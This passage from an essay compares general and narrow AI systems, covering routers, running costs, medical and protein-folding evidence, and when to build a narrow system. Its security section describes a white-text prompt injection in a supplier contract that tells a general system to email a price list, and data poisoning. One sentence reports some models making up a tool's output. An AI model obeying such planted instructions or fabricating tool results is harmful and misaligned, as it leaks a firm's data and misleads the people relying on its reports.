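| Varshney and colleagues, small models | 20 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 92.0% | 20% |
| Varshney and colleagues, mixed sizes | 9 | 82.2% | 83.4% | 89.4% | 17% |
| *LLMRouterBench*, small models | 20 | 68.0% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 17% |
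| Perifanis and colleagues, small models | 20 | 68.8% | 72.1% | 91.9% | 14% |

Better designs have not closed the gap between real routers and a perfect one. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five collections of questions, and the best method on each still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. A method that looks up similar past requests ranked in the top two on all five. Using ten times as much training data and larger, better-trained text encoders raised scores by only 1.24 points on average. Lucky answers from the models explain little of the gap. When Lu and colleagues counted a model as correct only if most of ten attempts were right, the perfect router's score on one collection fell from 82.7% to 81.7%.

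Their explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are good on average. A router may therefore overlook a narrow system that excels at one rare task. Two of the leading routers in *LLMRouterBench* succeeded less than a quarter of the time on questions that at most three of the 20 small models could answer.

Savings are uncertain too. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested routers that choose among 13 leading models. OpenRouter, a commercial router, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less money, but that figure comes from the cheapest of its settings that did so. Perifanis and colleagues fixed their router's setting before the final test, as a user would have to, and found no savings at equal accuracy.

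The manager often doesn't need a router, because she knows what kind of task she has. Lee tried a fixed list that assigns one model to each of seven kinds of task. The best single model failed on 29 questions that some other model could answer, and a list of this kind corrected 21 of those failures. The version that Lee adopted answered 262 of the 294 questions correctly for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 with the best single model. Lee drew up the list from the same questions used to score it, which makes the result look better than it should. Still, a fixed list might replace most of what a router does for familiar tasks, though it wouldn't cover a task that nobody expected.

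### Requests unlike those in training

Tests on unfamiliar requests bear most directly on Garfinkel's argument. Perifanis and colleagues trained a router on four of five subject areas, such as mathematics and code, and tested it on the fifth. Averaged over all five areas, different versions of the router scored between 65.4% and 67.3% on the area left out of training. Sending every request to the best single model, without a router, would have scored about 69%, although that comparison is a little unfair because it picks the best model in hindsight.

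A router's accuracy depends heavily on how unfamiliar the requests are. A router that Varshney and colleagues trained on science questions scored only 0.74 points lower on the humanities and social sciences than one trained on everything. But removing Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard research-level questions, from the training data lowered accuracy on those questions from 44.3% to 32.9%.

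The 2026 paper *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* reports a steeper fall in correct routing decisions, from 78.7% on familiar requests to 39.2% on medical questions. The router sent 621 hard questions to the weakest model and made only one error in the other direction. But the paper also shows that the router had learned very little even about familiar requests, since always choosing the weakest model would have been right for about 79% of them.

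A router can outperform the largest model even on kinds of task absent from its training. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on three such kinds of task. The paper's own router averaged 66.1%, compared with 64.5% from always using the largest model. Two earlier routers averaged only 44.6% and 52.5%.

Sending unfamiliar requests to a general system works as a safeguard only if the router can detect that they are unfamiliar. Perifanis and colleagues let their router decline requests when its estimate of their requirements was too uncertain, using a threshold set on familiar requests. In new subject areas, it declined about 3% of requests, and accuracy on the rest rose only from 65.32% to 65.38%.

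Nearly all the candidates in these tests were general language models, so the results apply only partly to separately built narrow systems. A customs-form reader and a complaints program are easier to tell apart than two chatbots. But choosing the wrong one is also worse, because a chatbot that is weak at chemistry may still answer a chemistry question correctly, while the complaints program cannot read a customs form at all.

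### Three cooks and one meal

Some jobs need several systems at once, which Garfinkel compared to three people cooking a meal together. Suppose one cook would need 90 minutes, while three specialists would each do their part in 20% less time, for a total of 72 minutes of work. If each specialist also spends more than six minutes talking and waiting, the meal takes more labour than it would with one cook, although it is still ready much sooner.

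Narrow systems can pass work to each other quickly, but information can be lost on the way. Suppose an importer uses one system to translate contracts and another to pick out delivery dates. If the first turns "30 days after shipment" into "30 days after order", the second cannot detect the error, because it receives only the translation. A single system with access to the original contract could check. It would also make mistakes at each step, however, so only the additional errors from handing work over count as a coordination cost.

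A firm has to arrange such a chain of systems only once if its tasks never change, but it has to arrange a new one for each unforeseen task that needs a new combination of systems. Uncertainty about future tasks can therefore add to the work of coordination.

### An auction for work

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) coordinated AI agents through an auction instead of a manager. The agents all use the same language model, but each has its own prompts for when to offer to act and what to do. At each step, the agents whose conditions fit the situation bid, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward for a good result.

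For example, a search agent might bid 2 and find the right document, after which a reading agent bids 5, answers the question and earns 10. The search agent gains 3 and the reading agent gains 5. Agents also pay rent. Those that run out of money disappear, and the richest ones produce altered copies. A new agent always bids slightly more than its rivals, so it wins the first auction it enters and gets at least one trial.

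In one test, agents answered financial research questions using four tools, such as web search. Each specialist could use only one tool, while a single agent could use all four. After 30 training tasks, the specialists answered 60% of 20 test questions correctly and the single agent answered 45%, a difference of three questions. In a mathematics test with the Llama-3.1-8B model, the specialists' best run scored 57.0%, above the 51.9% of an unrestricted agent, but their average was 43.9%.

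Qi and colleagues then added an agent with all four tools to the financial market, to see whether it would drive out the specialists. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists in company filings and in web search each grew to between five and eight agents. Qi and colleagues explain that the auction rewards usefulness at a particular step, not breadth. The specialists' prompts developed precise rules about when to act and what evidence to accept, while the generalist's prompt filled with broad instructions that weakened one another.

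The experiment is good evidence that narrow *instructions* can beat broad ones, but much weaker evidence about separately built systems. All the agents ran on one general model, so they could read each other's work without anyone converting files, and adding a specialist required only a new prompt. None of the specialists ran on a cheaper model of its own. The closest equivalent in the importer's office would be one rented general system with a separate set of instructions for each task. Even then, choosing an agent takes some computing, because every agent has to check at every step whether to bid.

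### What AI can take over

Proponents of comprehensive AI services can reply that AI will do the selecting and connecting. Much of this work suits an AI agent, which can search catalogues, read documentation, convert records and write the code that links two programs. Suppose these jobs make up $300 of the $500 and an agent does them for $10. The break-even volume falls from about 31,000 forms to 14,400 for the $50 form reader, but by less than 4% for a reader that costs $5,000 to build and $2,500 in waiting. Cheaper selection and connection therefore matter most when good narrow systems are already on sale.

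Judging whether a system fits is harder to delegate. Perifanis and colleagues had an AI model choose directly among the 20 candidates after reading profiles of their past results. It scored 68.8%, about the same as always using the best single model, while their router scored 72.6% on the same questions. An agent can run its own tests, but like a builder, it first needs someone to provide correct answers for a new kind of form. The firm also has to approve each new supplier that will see its contracts, partly because every added connection brings security risks.

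### Changing general systems

General systems have switching costs as well. If the provider withdraws a version or raises its price, the manager may have to move every task at once. Connecting to a new system is often easy. Lee, for example, reached 14 models from seven companies through one gateway. Testing is also cheap when correct answers are already on file. Running all 294 of Lee's questions once on all 14 models cost about $50.

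Changing the general system is expensive where people have to judge the results. If a clerk on $20 an hour spends five hours rechecking each of 50 tasks, the change costs $5,000, as much as adopting ten narrow systems at $500 each. A router's developer also has to test the new version, because the old version's test scores may no longer show how well the new one answers. But the manager pays these costs only when she changes general systems. When an unexpected task arrives, the general system is already connected and approved, so she only has to find out whether it does the work well enough.

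## What generality costs

The cost model's main example assumes that the general system costs ten times as much per customs form as the narrow one and does equally good work. Both assumptions were invented. Premise 3 depends on the actual quality of a general system's work, and premise 4 depends on both its quality and its price.

### The price of size

Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training. A model with 7 billion parameters does about 14 billion operations per token, and one with 70 billion does ten times as many. The parameters also have to fit in the chips' memory. At two bytes each, 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes, so they need at least five H100s, while 7 billion fit on one.

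Some large models, called *mixture-of-experts* models, avoid part of this cost by using only some of their parameters for each token. *MyAG* (2026), which describes a framework for designing and comparing AI agents, treats the cost per token as proportional to the number of parameters in use. By that measure, mixture-of-experts models gave better value than models that use all their parameters for every token. But the measure leaves out the memory needed to hold all the parameters.

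Peter Belcak and colleagues estimate in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters involves 10 to 30 times as much delay, energy and computation as serving one with 7 billion. That is close to what one would expect from size alone, since the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters. Belcak and colleagues conclude that agents should use small models by default and large ones sparingly. According to *Exstill* (2026), which presents a chip for running models, they also estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls to large models in three open agent frameworks.

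NVIDIA describes the paper as its own (NVIDIA, 2025). The company sells chips for running both large and small models, so it isn't obvious which conclusion would suit it. But several of the paper's examples of efficient models and serving software are NVIDIA products, so outside measurements are especially useful.

Belcak and colleagues answer the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that the studies behind this claim use the same design for models of every size, whereas small models can use designs that suit their size. A small model is also cheap enough to run that it can reason for longer, and agents split hard problems into steps too simple to need deep understanding. A developer can also fine-tune a small model until it is reliable enough on one task. Fine-tuning is probably their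 best reply for a task like reading customs forms, but it reintroduces the creation cost.

Belcak and colleagues are less confident about the objection that large models are cheaper to run because so many people share them. A provider can keep a popular general model busy, while a narrow one often sits idle and its owner still has to pay people to maintain it. Suppose a narrow model needs a tenth as much computing per form, but its chip is busy 5% of the time and the general model's chip is busy 50% of the time. The two then cost the same per form. Belcak and colleagues accept that which is cheaper varies from case to case, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models. They also accept that the industry may stay with large models because it has already invested so much in them.

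Later measurements complicate the comparison by counting failures. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, measured the energy that 15 open models used on two kinds of agent task. In one, the model kept the running total of an order as items came and went. In the other, it called tools to change a customer's orders. One wrong step spoils the whole task, and a failed attempt still uses energy. If the agent starts again after each failure,

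energy per completed task = *L* × *e* / *r*ᴸ,

where *L* is the number of steps, *e* is the energy per step and *r* is the chance of getting a step right.

Suppose a small model gets 95% of steps right and a large one 99%, and the small one uses a tenth as much energy per step. On a 20-step task, the small model's advantage in energy per completed task shrinks from ten times to about four. Beyond about 56 steps, the large model uses less energy. Siraj and Barbati found the same pattern in tests. On 20-step tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. On 100-step tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters needed slightly more than a quarter as much energy as one with 1.7 billion.

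These were all general models, and fine-tuning could change the result a great deal. If it raised the small model's success rate from 95% to 98% per step, the small model would use less energy on tasks of up to about 227 steps. Reading a customs form takes only a few steps, so a small model has the advantage there even without fine-tuning, as long as somebody notices its mistakes. Managing a shipment from order to delivery might take a hundred steps.

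A failed task also costs the user more than the wasted computing. In one test reported in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), moving an agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate by 26.7 percentage points and its cost by 2.7 cents per task. In that test, the large model is worth the extra money if a failed task costs the user more than about ten cents. The test had only 40 tasks, so the true threshold could plausibly be from 7 to 19 cents.

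A model's size adds to its cost separately from its generality. *Claw-Eval* (2026) lists what seven general models cost for each task they solved in all three attempts, from 31 cents with Gemini 3 Flash to $2.74 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models accept a wide range of tasks, so breadth doesn't explain the almost ninefold difference. The cheaper one passed 48% of the tasks and the more expensive one 56%, so a user who needs breadth but can tolerate some failures can pay much less. The estimate of 10 to 30 times measures the cost of generality only where a small model trained for the task matches a large general model and a small general model doesn't.

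### Does breadth have to reduce quality?

People who hold this view often cite the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that search a finite set for the best item by checking items one at a time, without repeats. Any two such methods find equally good values on average after the same number of checks, if every possible way of assigning values to the items is given equal weight. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples. All learning methods are equally accurate on cases they have not seen when their accuracy is averaged over every possible pattern of right answers.

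Suppose three customs forms are each either valid or invalid, which makes eight possible patterns. A program learns the right answers for the first two forms and predicts the third. The eight patterns form four pairs that differ only in the third form. The program makes the same prediction for both patterns in a pair, so whatever rule it uses, it is right in four patterns and wrong in four.

The theorem gives equal weight to every pattern, including those in which a form's validity has nothing to do with what is written on it, but real tasks don't follow every pattern equally often. The theorem doesn't favour narrow systems either, since a specialised customs program also does no better than a coin toss when averaged over all eight patterns. It implies that a method needs assumptions that fit its problems. But the assumption that similar wording usually has a similar meaning fits contracts,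 complaints and customs forms alike, so one system can use it for all three.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue against a system that can do literally anything. They then make the same point about resources. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few should do better. They think it highly unlikely that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will beat a specialist at either. Their main evidence is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes because its developers designed and trained it for that task.

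The argument from resources is better than the one from the theorem, but it depends on how much work on one task helps with others. Suppose a developer divides a budget equally among 50 tasks. If work on one task doesn't help with the others, each task benefits from 2% of the budget. If every dollar spent on one task is worth ten cents to each of the others, each task benefits from the equivalent of 11.8%. The general system should then outperform 50 specialists that share the same budget, but not a single specialist built with the whole budget.

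General and narrow systems also rarely have equal budgets. If a developer spends $1 billion training a general model and just a thousandth of one per cent of it helps with customs forms, $10,000 has gone towards that task, twice what the importer would have spent on her own reader. General systems have a harder time competing on protein folding because well-funded teams have worked on it for years.

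Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general system might match the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. They see mixture-of-experts models as an acknowledgement of this. But the importer would still be buying one product that does many kinds of work, so for her it would count as a general system.

*Negative transfer* occurs when learning one task makes a system worse at another, and *positive transfer* when it makes the system better. Training adjusts each parameter in whichever direction reduces mistakes on the current examples, and two tasks can push the same parameter in opposite directions. A small model may also lack the capacity to learn both tasks well. For example, "1.500 kg" means one and a half tonnes on a Vietnamese form but one and a half kilograms on an American one. A model that cannot tell which country a form comes from will get worse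 at one kind as it learns the other. If the form names the country, a large enough model can learn both rules, and most of what it learns about forms will help with both kinds.

Two recent projects show how much the harm can vary. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a general language model to predict the shapes of proteins. Its accuracy on 350 general exam questions then fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, even though a quarter of its language training data was general. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGemma, which Google made by further training its general model, Gemma 3, on medical data. MedGemma lost only a little general ability. Its developers had limited medical images to about 12% of the mixture in one main stage of training, but the projects differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller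 loss to that alone. The medical training also transferred to new medical tasks, which MedGemma learned better than Gemma 3 did, especially from few examples.

### Stein's paradox

According to *Stein's paradox*, estimating several quantities together can be more accurate than estimating each alone, even if they have nothing to do with one another. Suppose the manager wants to know the average delay at each of ten ports. She has one measurement per port, with bell-shaped random error and an expected squared error of 1. She could use each measurement as it stands, for an expected total error of 10. Or she could guess each delay in advance and pull the measurements towards her guesses:

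new estimate = guess + (1 − 8/*S*) × (measurement − guess),

where *S* is the sum of the ten squared differences between measurements and guesses. The 8 is the number of quantities minus two, and the method works for three quantities or more. Whatever the true delays and however bad the guesses, the expected total error is below 10. If all the guesses are exactly right, it falls to 2. If every guess is wrong by ten units, it falls only to about 9.94.

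El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, find this a compelling statistical argument for learning from all kinds of data together, but point out two weaknesses. The result is about information, not computing, and a general method may need far more computing. It also assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. In practice, combining data can reveal people's identities, and malicious users can plant false examples that affect everything the system learns.

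A more important limit for the importer is that the guarantee covers only the total error. If nine guesses are exactly right and the tenth is off by five units, pooling lowers the total expected error from 10 to about 8 but raises the expected error for the tenth port from 1 to about 2.7. Pooling can therefore improve average performance while worsening performance on an unusual task that the importer may need.

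### Medical exams, images and everyday questions

MedGemma is a fairly clean test of specialisation because Sellergren and colleagues compared it with the general model it was based on and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except for the chest X-ray score, which balances missed findings against false alarms.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B (general) | MedGemma 27B (medical) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (general, much larger) |
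|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 74.9 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Harder, expert-level questions | 15.7 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 26.2 | 49.9 | 37.0 |
| Tissue samples | 42.2 | 71.6 | 42.7 |
| Skin conditions | 66.9 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Retinal scans | 20.3 | 75.3 | 27.7 |

MedGemma beats the general model of the same size on every test. It loses to the larger general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on written questions and skin conditions, but wins easily on tissue samples and retinal scans. It was trained on other images from the same collections as those last two tests, which probably helped. It also won on these X-rays, though it wasn't trained on images from their source. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so newer general models may have narrowed these gaps.

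The smallest MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on tissue samples (69.8%) and retinal scans (64.9%). The study's most expensive model cost 500 times as much to run. But the small MedGemma had trouble following instructions in simulated consultations, where it had to question a patient and interpret examinations before making a diagnosis.

If the importer's general system were as far behind a narrow system on her forms as Gemini 2.5 Pro is on retinal scans, and each mistake cost $10, the narrow system would repay its $8,000 cost after about 1,700 uses. If the two systems did equally good work, that would take 444,000 uses.

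The evidence on doctors' everyday questions is contradictory. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The systems were OpenEvidence (a specialised service for doctors), Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more often than it lost, by 24.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini lost slightly more often than they won, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won by 21.1 points. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also favoured it, though less strongly.

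*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone that found the opposite. Slightly older versions of Claude and GPT, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat both OpenEvidence and a rival medical service, UpToDate. Three AI models judged the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and 12 doctors judged the answers to another 100 real questions from physicians. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann stands by the study.

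OpenEvidence had an interest in the other study too. It emailed the survey to 12,000 doctors, of whom 1.2% completed it, and supplied the main set of questions from its own users. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT. Each kind of system therefore won on questions that people had chosen to ask that kind of system. Doctors may already divide their work this way. Adam Rodman, a physician Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

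Training on a broad subject such as medicine does not always help with a particular task. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones, although MedGemma often came second. The models differed in age and size, so the result does not show that medical training is useless.

*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a much narrower system, a model with 0.1 billion parameters fine-tuned on one hospital's records. It sorted patients' requests better than either a general model with 7 billion parameters or a specialised medical model. The medical model contained information about how the diabetes drug metformin behaves in the body, but the task was to apply the hospital's own rules, for instance to recognise a request for a repeat prescription. Only the small model was trained on that hospital's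 data, so the comparison is uneven. An importer's rules for handling complaints could give a narrow system a similar advantage, unless she can write them down for a general one.

### Proteins, with and without tools

Protein folding supports Goldfeder and colleagues' argument more clearly. Liu and colleagues asked four leading chat models to write out the coordinates of proteins without tools. The models scored between 0.147 and 0.224 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while random chains scored between 0.138 and 0.149 on the same proteins. On a fuller set of 334 proteins, the specialised program ESMFold averaged 0.869.

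Calpha, the system that Liu and colleagues built around a general language model, scored 0.808 on those 334 proteins. Much of it is specialised, with one protein model reading the amino acid sequence and another producing the shape from the language model's output. The two protein models scored 0.822 when connected directly, and adding the language model did not improve accuracy in any of the comparisons. Calpha did noticeably worse than the directly connected models on chains of 300 to 600 amino acids, although the two set-ups also differed in training. OpenDDE, a specialised system that looks up related proteins, scored 0.938.

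A general model can also leave the specialised work to other software. Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, let language models operate Rosetta, a largely physics-based program for designing proteins. At each step, the model reads a summary of the current designs, chooses a type of change, fills in the settings and sees the result. For proteins built from the 20 standard amino acids, the agent matched specialised design models. Those models could not handle a task that required a non-standard amino acid, for which they lacked training data. The agent did about as well on that task as a procedure written by human experts.

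This is a small example of the situation Garfinkel had in mind, because a slight change in the task made the narrow systems useless while the general one could still do it. But the general model needed Rosetta, whose commands were too confusing until Teneggi and colleagues simplified them. In one case, the model's instruction to discourage designs with more than five copies of an amino acid encouraged them instead. Longer prompts helped only a little. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) similarly reports that most leading models could identify the right tool for designing proteins, but many often failed to run it, and some made up its output.

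If a general system finds and runs specialised tools for the importer, she has to pay for both the system and the tools, which somebody still has to create. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, want arrangements like this to replace giant general models. Their plan still uses a general model, but a small one, which receives each request and divides it among specialists, such as one for law and one for biochemistry.

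The narrow systems that did best in these comparisons had plenty of data to learn from. MedGemma's developers used millions of medical images with descriptions, and Calpha's folding stage used 84,658 protein chains. Nobody has such a collection for a new task. The comparisons therefore probably exaggerate the advantage a new narrow system would have on such tasks, where Garfinkel's argument is strongest. But the chat models' failure at protein folding suggests that a general system may be almost useless at a new task, particularly one that involves something other than ordinary text.

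### Costs missing from the price

Suppose a supplier's contract contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to email the importer's price list to a stranger. A program that can only translate will at worst translate the instruction, but a general system that can also read the importer's files and send email might follow it.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give several reasons why general systems are easier to attack. A model that accepts long and varied inputs gives an attacker more ways to craft a harmful one. Broad training data also makes *poisoning*, in which someone plants harmful examples in that data, harder to prevent. The usual defence is to remove examples that look unlike the rest. But in data that mixes medical papers, jokes and computer code, genuine examples already differ so much that planted ones don't stand out. Poisoning is also harder to prevent in models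 with more parameters.

Engineers limit the damage from such attacks by giving each part of a system only the access it needs. The importer can do some of this herself by switching off email and file access whenever the general system translates a contract. But she then has to choose the right permissions for every new task, and limiting access doesn't protect against poisoned training data.

Using many narrow systems has its own risks. If 50 suppliers each have an independent 1% chance of a security breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is roughly 40%. Each breach would expose only a fiftieth of the firm's work, so the expected loss is the same as with a single general supplier that has a 1% chance of exposing everything. Splitting up the work makes it much less likely that all of it will be exposed, but it reduces the expected loss only if each narrow supplier is safer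 than the general one.

A general system is also harder to specify and verify. The manager can write down much of what a customs-form reader must do, for instance that every weight needs a unit. She cannot write a similar list for a system meant to do any task. If 300 examples are enough to test one task, 50 tasks need 15,000, and she has none for a task that nobody has thought of. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that some fairly narrow tasks, including translation and drafting emails, are also extremely hard to specify. They also warn against too much specialisation, because a tool that fits one setting too closely may not work in another.

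The provider of a general system bears only part of these costs. It has good reasons to add services, because each can make the others more valuable and keep customers from leaving. The importer is harmed if the system fails at an unusual task the provider never tested. Other people may be harmed too, such as a supplier whose confidential contract leaks, or strangers who receive spam from an email assistant that attackers have taken over. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on Microsoft's cloud email, which compromised American institutions and may have endangered all of Microsoft's other customers. If the importer's provider had to compensate everyone its failures harmed, it would probably have to charge more than two cents a form.

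## When to replace a general system with a narrow one

In the cost model's main comparison, 50 of the 1,000 tasks on the manager's list came up. She did best by starting all 50 on the general system and moving the five largest to narrow systems after 20,000 uses each. To do that, she had to recognise large tasks early, which she usually can't do. A new kind of form might come ten times or a million. But she can put off the decision by using the general system from the first day, counting the forms, and paying for a narrow system only if they keep coming.

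### Two procedures that start with the general system

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by Belcak and colleagues, outlines six steps for developers whose AI agents rely on a large general model.

1. Record the calls that the agent makes to the model, apart from conversations with users. Keep the prompts, the answers and any commands to other tools, and encrypt the records.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples, then remove personal and confidential details.
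3. Use software to group similar calls, which shows which tasks recur.
4. For each recurring task, pick one or more small models that look capable of it, checking their licences and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune the small models on the recorded examples. The developer may train them to imitate the general model's answers, a technique called *distillation*.
6. Retrain the small models and the router from time to time as new records come in.

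The general system therefore produces training data for its own replacement as it works. An importer with 1,000 customs forms a day would have 10,000 examples in ten days. With ten forms a day, she would wait almost three years, but a narrow system is rarely worth building at that volume. The small model can also learn the large one's mistakes. If the general system reads "1.500 kg" as one and a half kilograms instead of 1,500, the small model will learn to do the same. Belcak and colleagues suggest keeping only examples from jobs that succeeded, which helps if somebody notices the failures.

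These steps include no test of whether a narrow system is worth its cost. In ForgeSystem, He and colleagues add such a test. A scheduler decides what to build, and a router decides which version of the software serves each need.

1. A new need arrives, and the router gives it to the general version at once.
2. The scheduler looks for new products, models and chips, and for similar projects in its own archive. It can start from nothing, from somebody else's product or from an archived one, and it estimates the benefit and cost of each. It goes ahead only if the expected benefit is larger.
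3. Agents build a candidate while the general version keeps working.
4. A separate process tests the candidate, starting with cheap checks such as whether the program compiles. It tests correctness and quality before speed. The builder can respond to a failure but cannot relax the tests or change the trusted answers.
5. Once the candidate passes and is ready for the move, the router sends later work to it. A better version can replace it in the same way.

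He and colleagues compare this to modernising old software by having a new program gradually take over while the service keeps running. Their experiments measure the finished products, not how well the scheduler picks projects. To pick well, the scheduler has to estimate how long each need will last, and the importer's manager doesn't know that.

### Deciding without a forecast

Computer scientists call this kind of decision the *ski rental problem*. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for a fixed price, and she doesn't know how many days she will ski. For the manager, using the general system is like renting, and building a narrow one is like buying. The standard rule is to rent until the rent paid equals the purchase price, and then buy. Cui and Dinitz (2025), in *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental*, credit Karlin and colleagues with first showing that this rule never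 costs more than twice as much as the best choice in hindsight.

To prove this, let *B* be the price of building the narrow system, and let *x* be the total extra cost of using the general system for as long as the task lasted. With hindsight, the manager would have built the narrow system at the start if *x* was more than *B*, and would never have built it otherwise. The least she could have paid is therefore the smaller of *x* and *B*.

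- If *x* is less than *B*, she never builds. She pays *x*, which is the best possible.
- If *x* is *B* or more, she pays *B* in extra costs and then *B* to build. Her total is 2*B*, and the best possible was *B*.

No other fixed rule has a better guarantee. Suppose she builds the narrow system after paying some other amount *T*, and the task then ends immediately. She has paid *T* + *B*, which is at least double the cost of the best choice, the smaller of *T* and *B*.

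At the cost model's original prices, creating and adopting a customs-form reader costs $5,500, and the general system costs 1.8 cents more per form than the reader. Waiting for the reader adds no cost of delay, because the general system does the work in the meantime. The manager should build the reader after the general system has processed about 306,000 forms ($5,500 / $0.018). This is the same as the break-even volume without the delay, but she now counts forms already processed instead of forecasting future ones.

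| Forms before the task ends | Extra cost under the rule | Best in hindsight | Ratio | Ratio with running costs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,800 | $1,800 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 306,000, ending just after she builds | $11,000 | $5,500 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 1,000,000 | $11,000 | $5,500 | 2.00 | 1.73 |

The factor of two applies only to costs above the narrow system's running cost of 0.2 cents a form. She pays at least that much per form with either system, so her total bill is always less than double the lowest possible bill.

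For the 50 tasks in the earlier comparison, the rule leaves the 45 small ones with the general system and moves each of the five large ones to a narrow system after 306,000 uses. The total cost is $74,000, compared with $109,000 for the general system alone and $46,500 for a manager with perfect foresight. The rule is for a manager who has no useful information about how long tasks last. If she knew only that small tasks stop at 10,000 uses, she could build a narrow system as soon as a task passed that number, and the total would be $47,400.

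She can also randomise. Let her choose a fraction *z* between 0 and 1, with larger fractions more likely (the probability density is *e*ᶻ/(*e* − 1)), and build once her extra cost reaches *z* × *B*. Suppose the task would cost *y* × *B* extra on the general system, where *y* is at most 1. In units of *B*, her expected cost is

∫₀ʸ (1 + *z*)*e*ᶻ/(*e* − 1) d*z* + *y* ∫ᵧ¹ *e*ᶻ/(*e* − 1) d*z* = *y* × *e*/(*e* − 1).

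The first part covers the cases in which the buyer builds before the task ends, and the second covers the cases in which the buyer doesn't. The best choice in hindsight costs *y*, so the expected ratio is *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58. The ratio is the same if *y* is more than 1. Cui and Dinitz also give the formula for a buyer who still pays a running cost after buying. If the narrow system costs a tenth as much per form as the general one, the expected ratio for the total cost is about 1.50.

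Although the random rule has a better average, *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) calculates that it can have a 38% chance of costing more than double the best choice, which the fixed rule never does. The importer faces that chance if the forms stop after about 153,000, half the fixed threshold. Randomising makes more sense for a firm with hundreds of tasks, where good and bad outcomes average out, than for one with a single large project.

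Partial information improves the guarantee. According to *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018), a decision-maker who knows only the average length of use can sometimes choose a better random rule. With an average of 109,000 uses for each of the 50 tasks, its formula gives an expected ratio of about 1.25. In *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*, Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026) consider a signal that is equally likely to come at any moment before the end, such as the first rumour that Vietnam will replace its customs form. The rumour gives no date, but an early one suggests that the end is near. With this signal, the best guarantees improve from 2 to about 1.48 for a fixed rule and from 1.58 to about 1.44 for a random one.

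The manager may also have intermediate options between renting and building outright, such as fine-tuning a cheap small model now and ordering a better one later. *Rent, Lease or Buy* (2008) studies this version of the problem. If money spent on one step counts towards the next, a random rule can still keep the expected ratio to 1.58. If every step starts from scratch, the paper's random rule guarantees an expected ratio of only 2.72, and no fixed rule can guarantee a ratio below about 3.6. So she should keep her labelled forms and tests in a format that the next system can use.

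### When general systems get cheaper

So far we have assumed that the general system will always cost two cents per form. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the price of a fixed level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen since 2023 by about 47% a quarter, or to about a thirteenth of its level each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of that work, gives the example of a 75% score on a test of graduate-level science. An OpenAI model reached that score in January 2025 at a cost of 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents.

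*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten a year. The pace also depends on how long ago models first reached that level. Roodman and Bye found that the price drops by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later, which is a factor of 4.7 a year. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Models have probably been able to read a customs form for some time, so the slower rate may be the better guide.

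Either rate greatly changes the calculation. Suppose the narrow system always costs 0.2 cents per form, while the general system's price falls from 2 cents to 0.2 cents.

| Yearly fall in the general system's price | Time until the prices are equal | Forms a day needed to repay $5,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Any number, given enough time |
| 4.7 times | 18 months | 1,740 |
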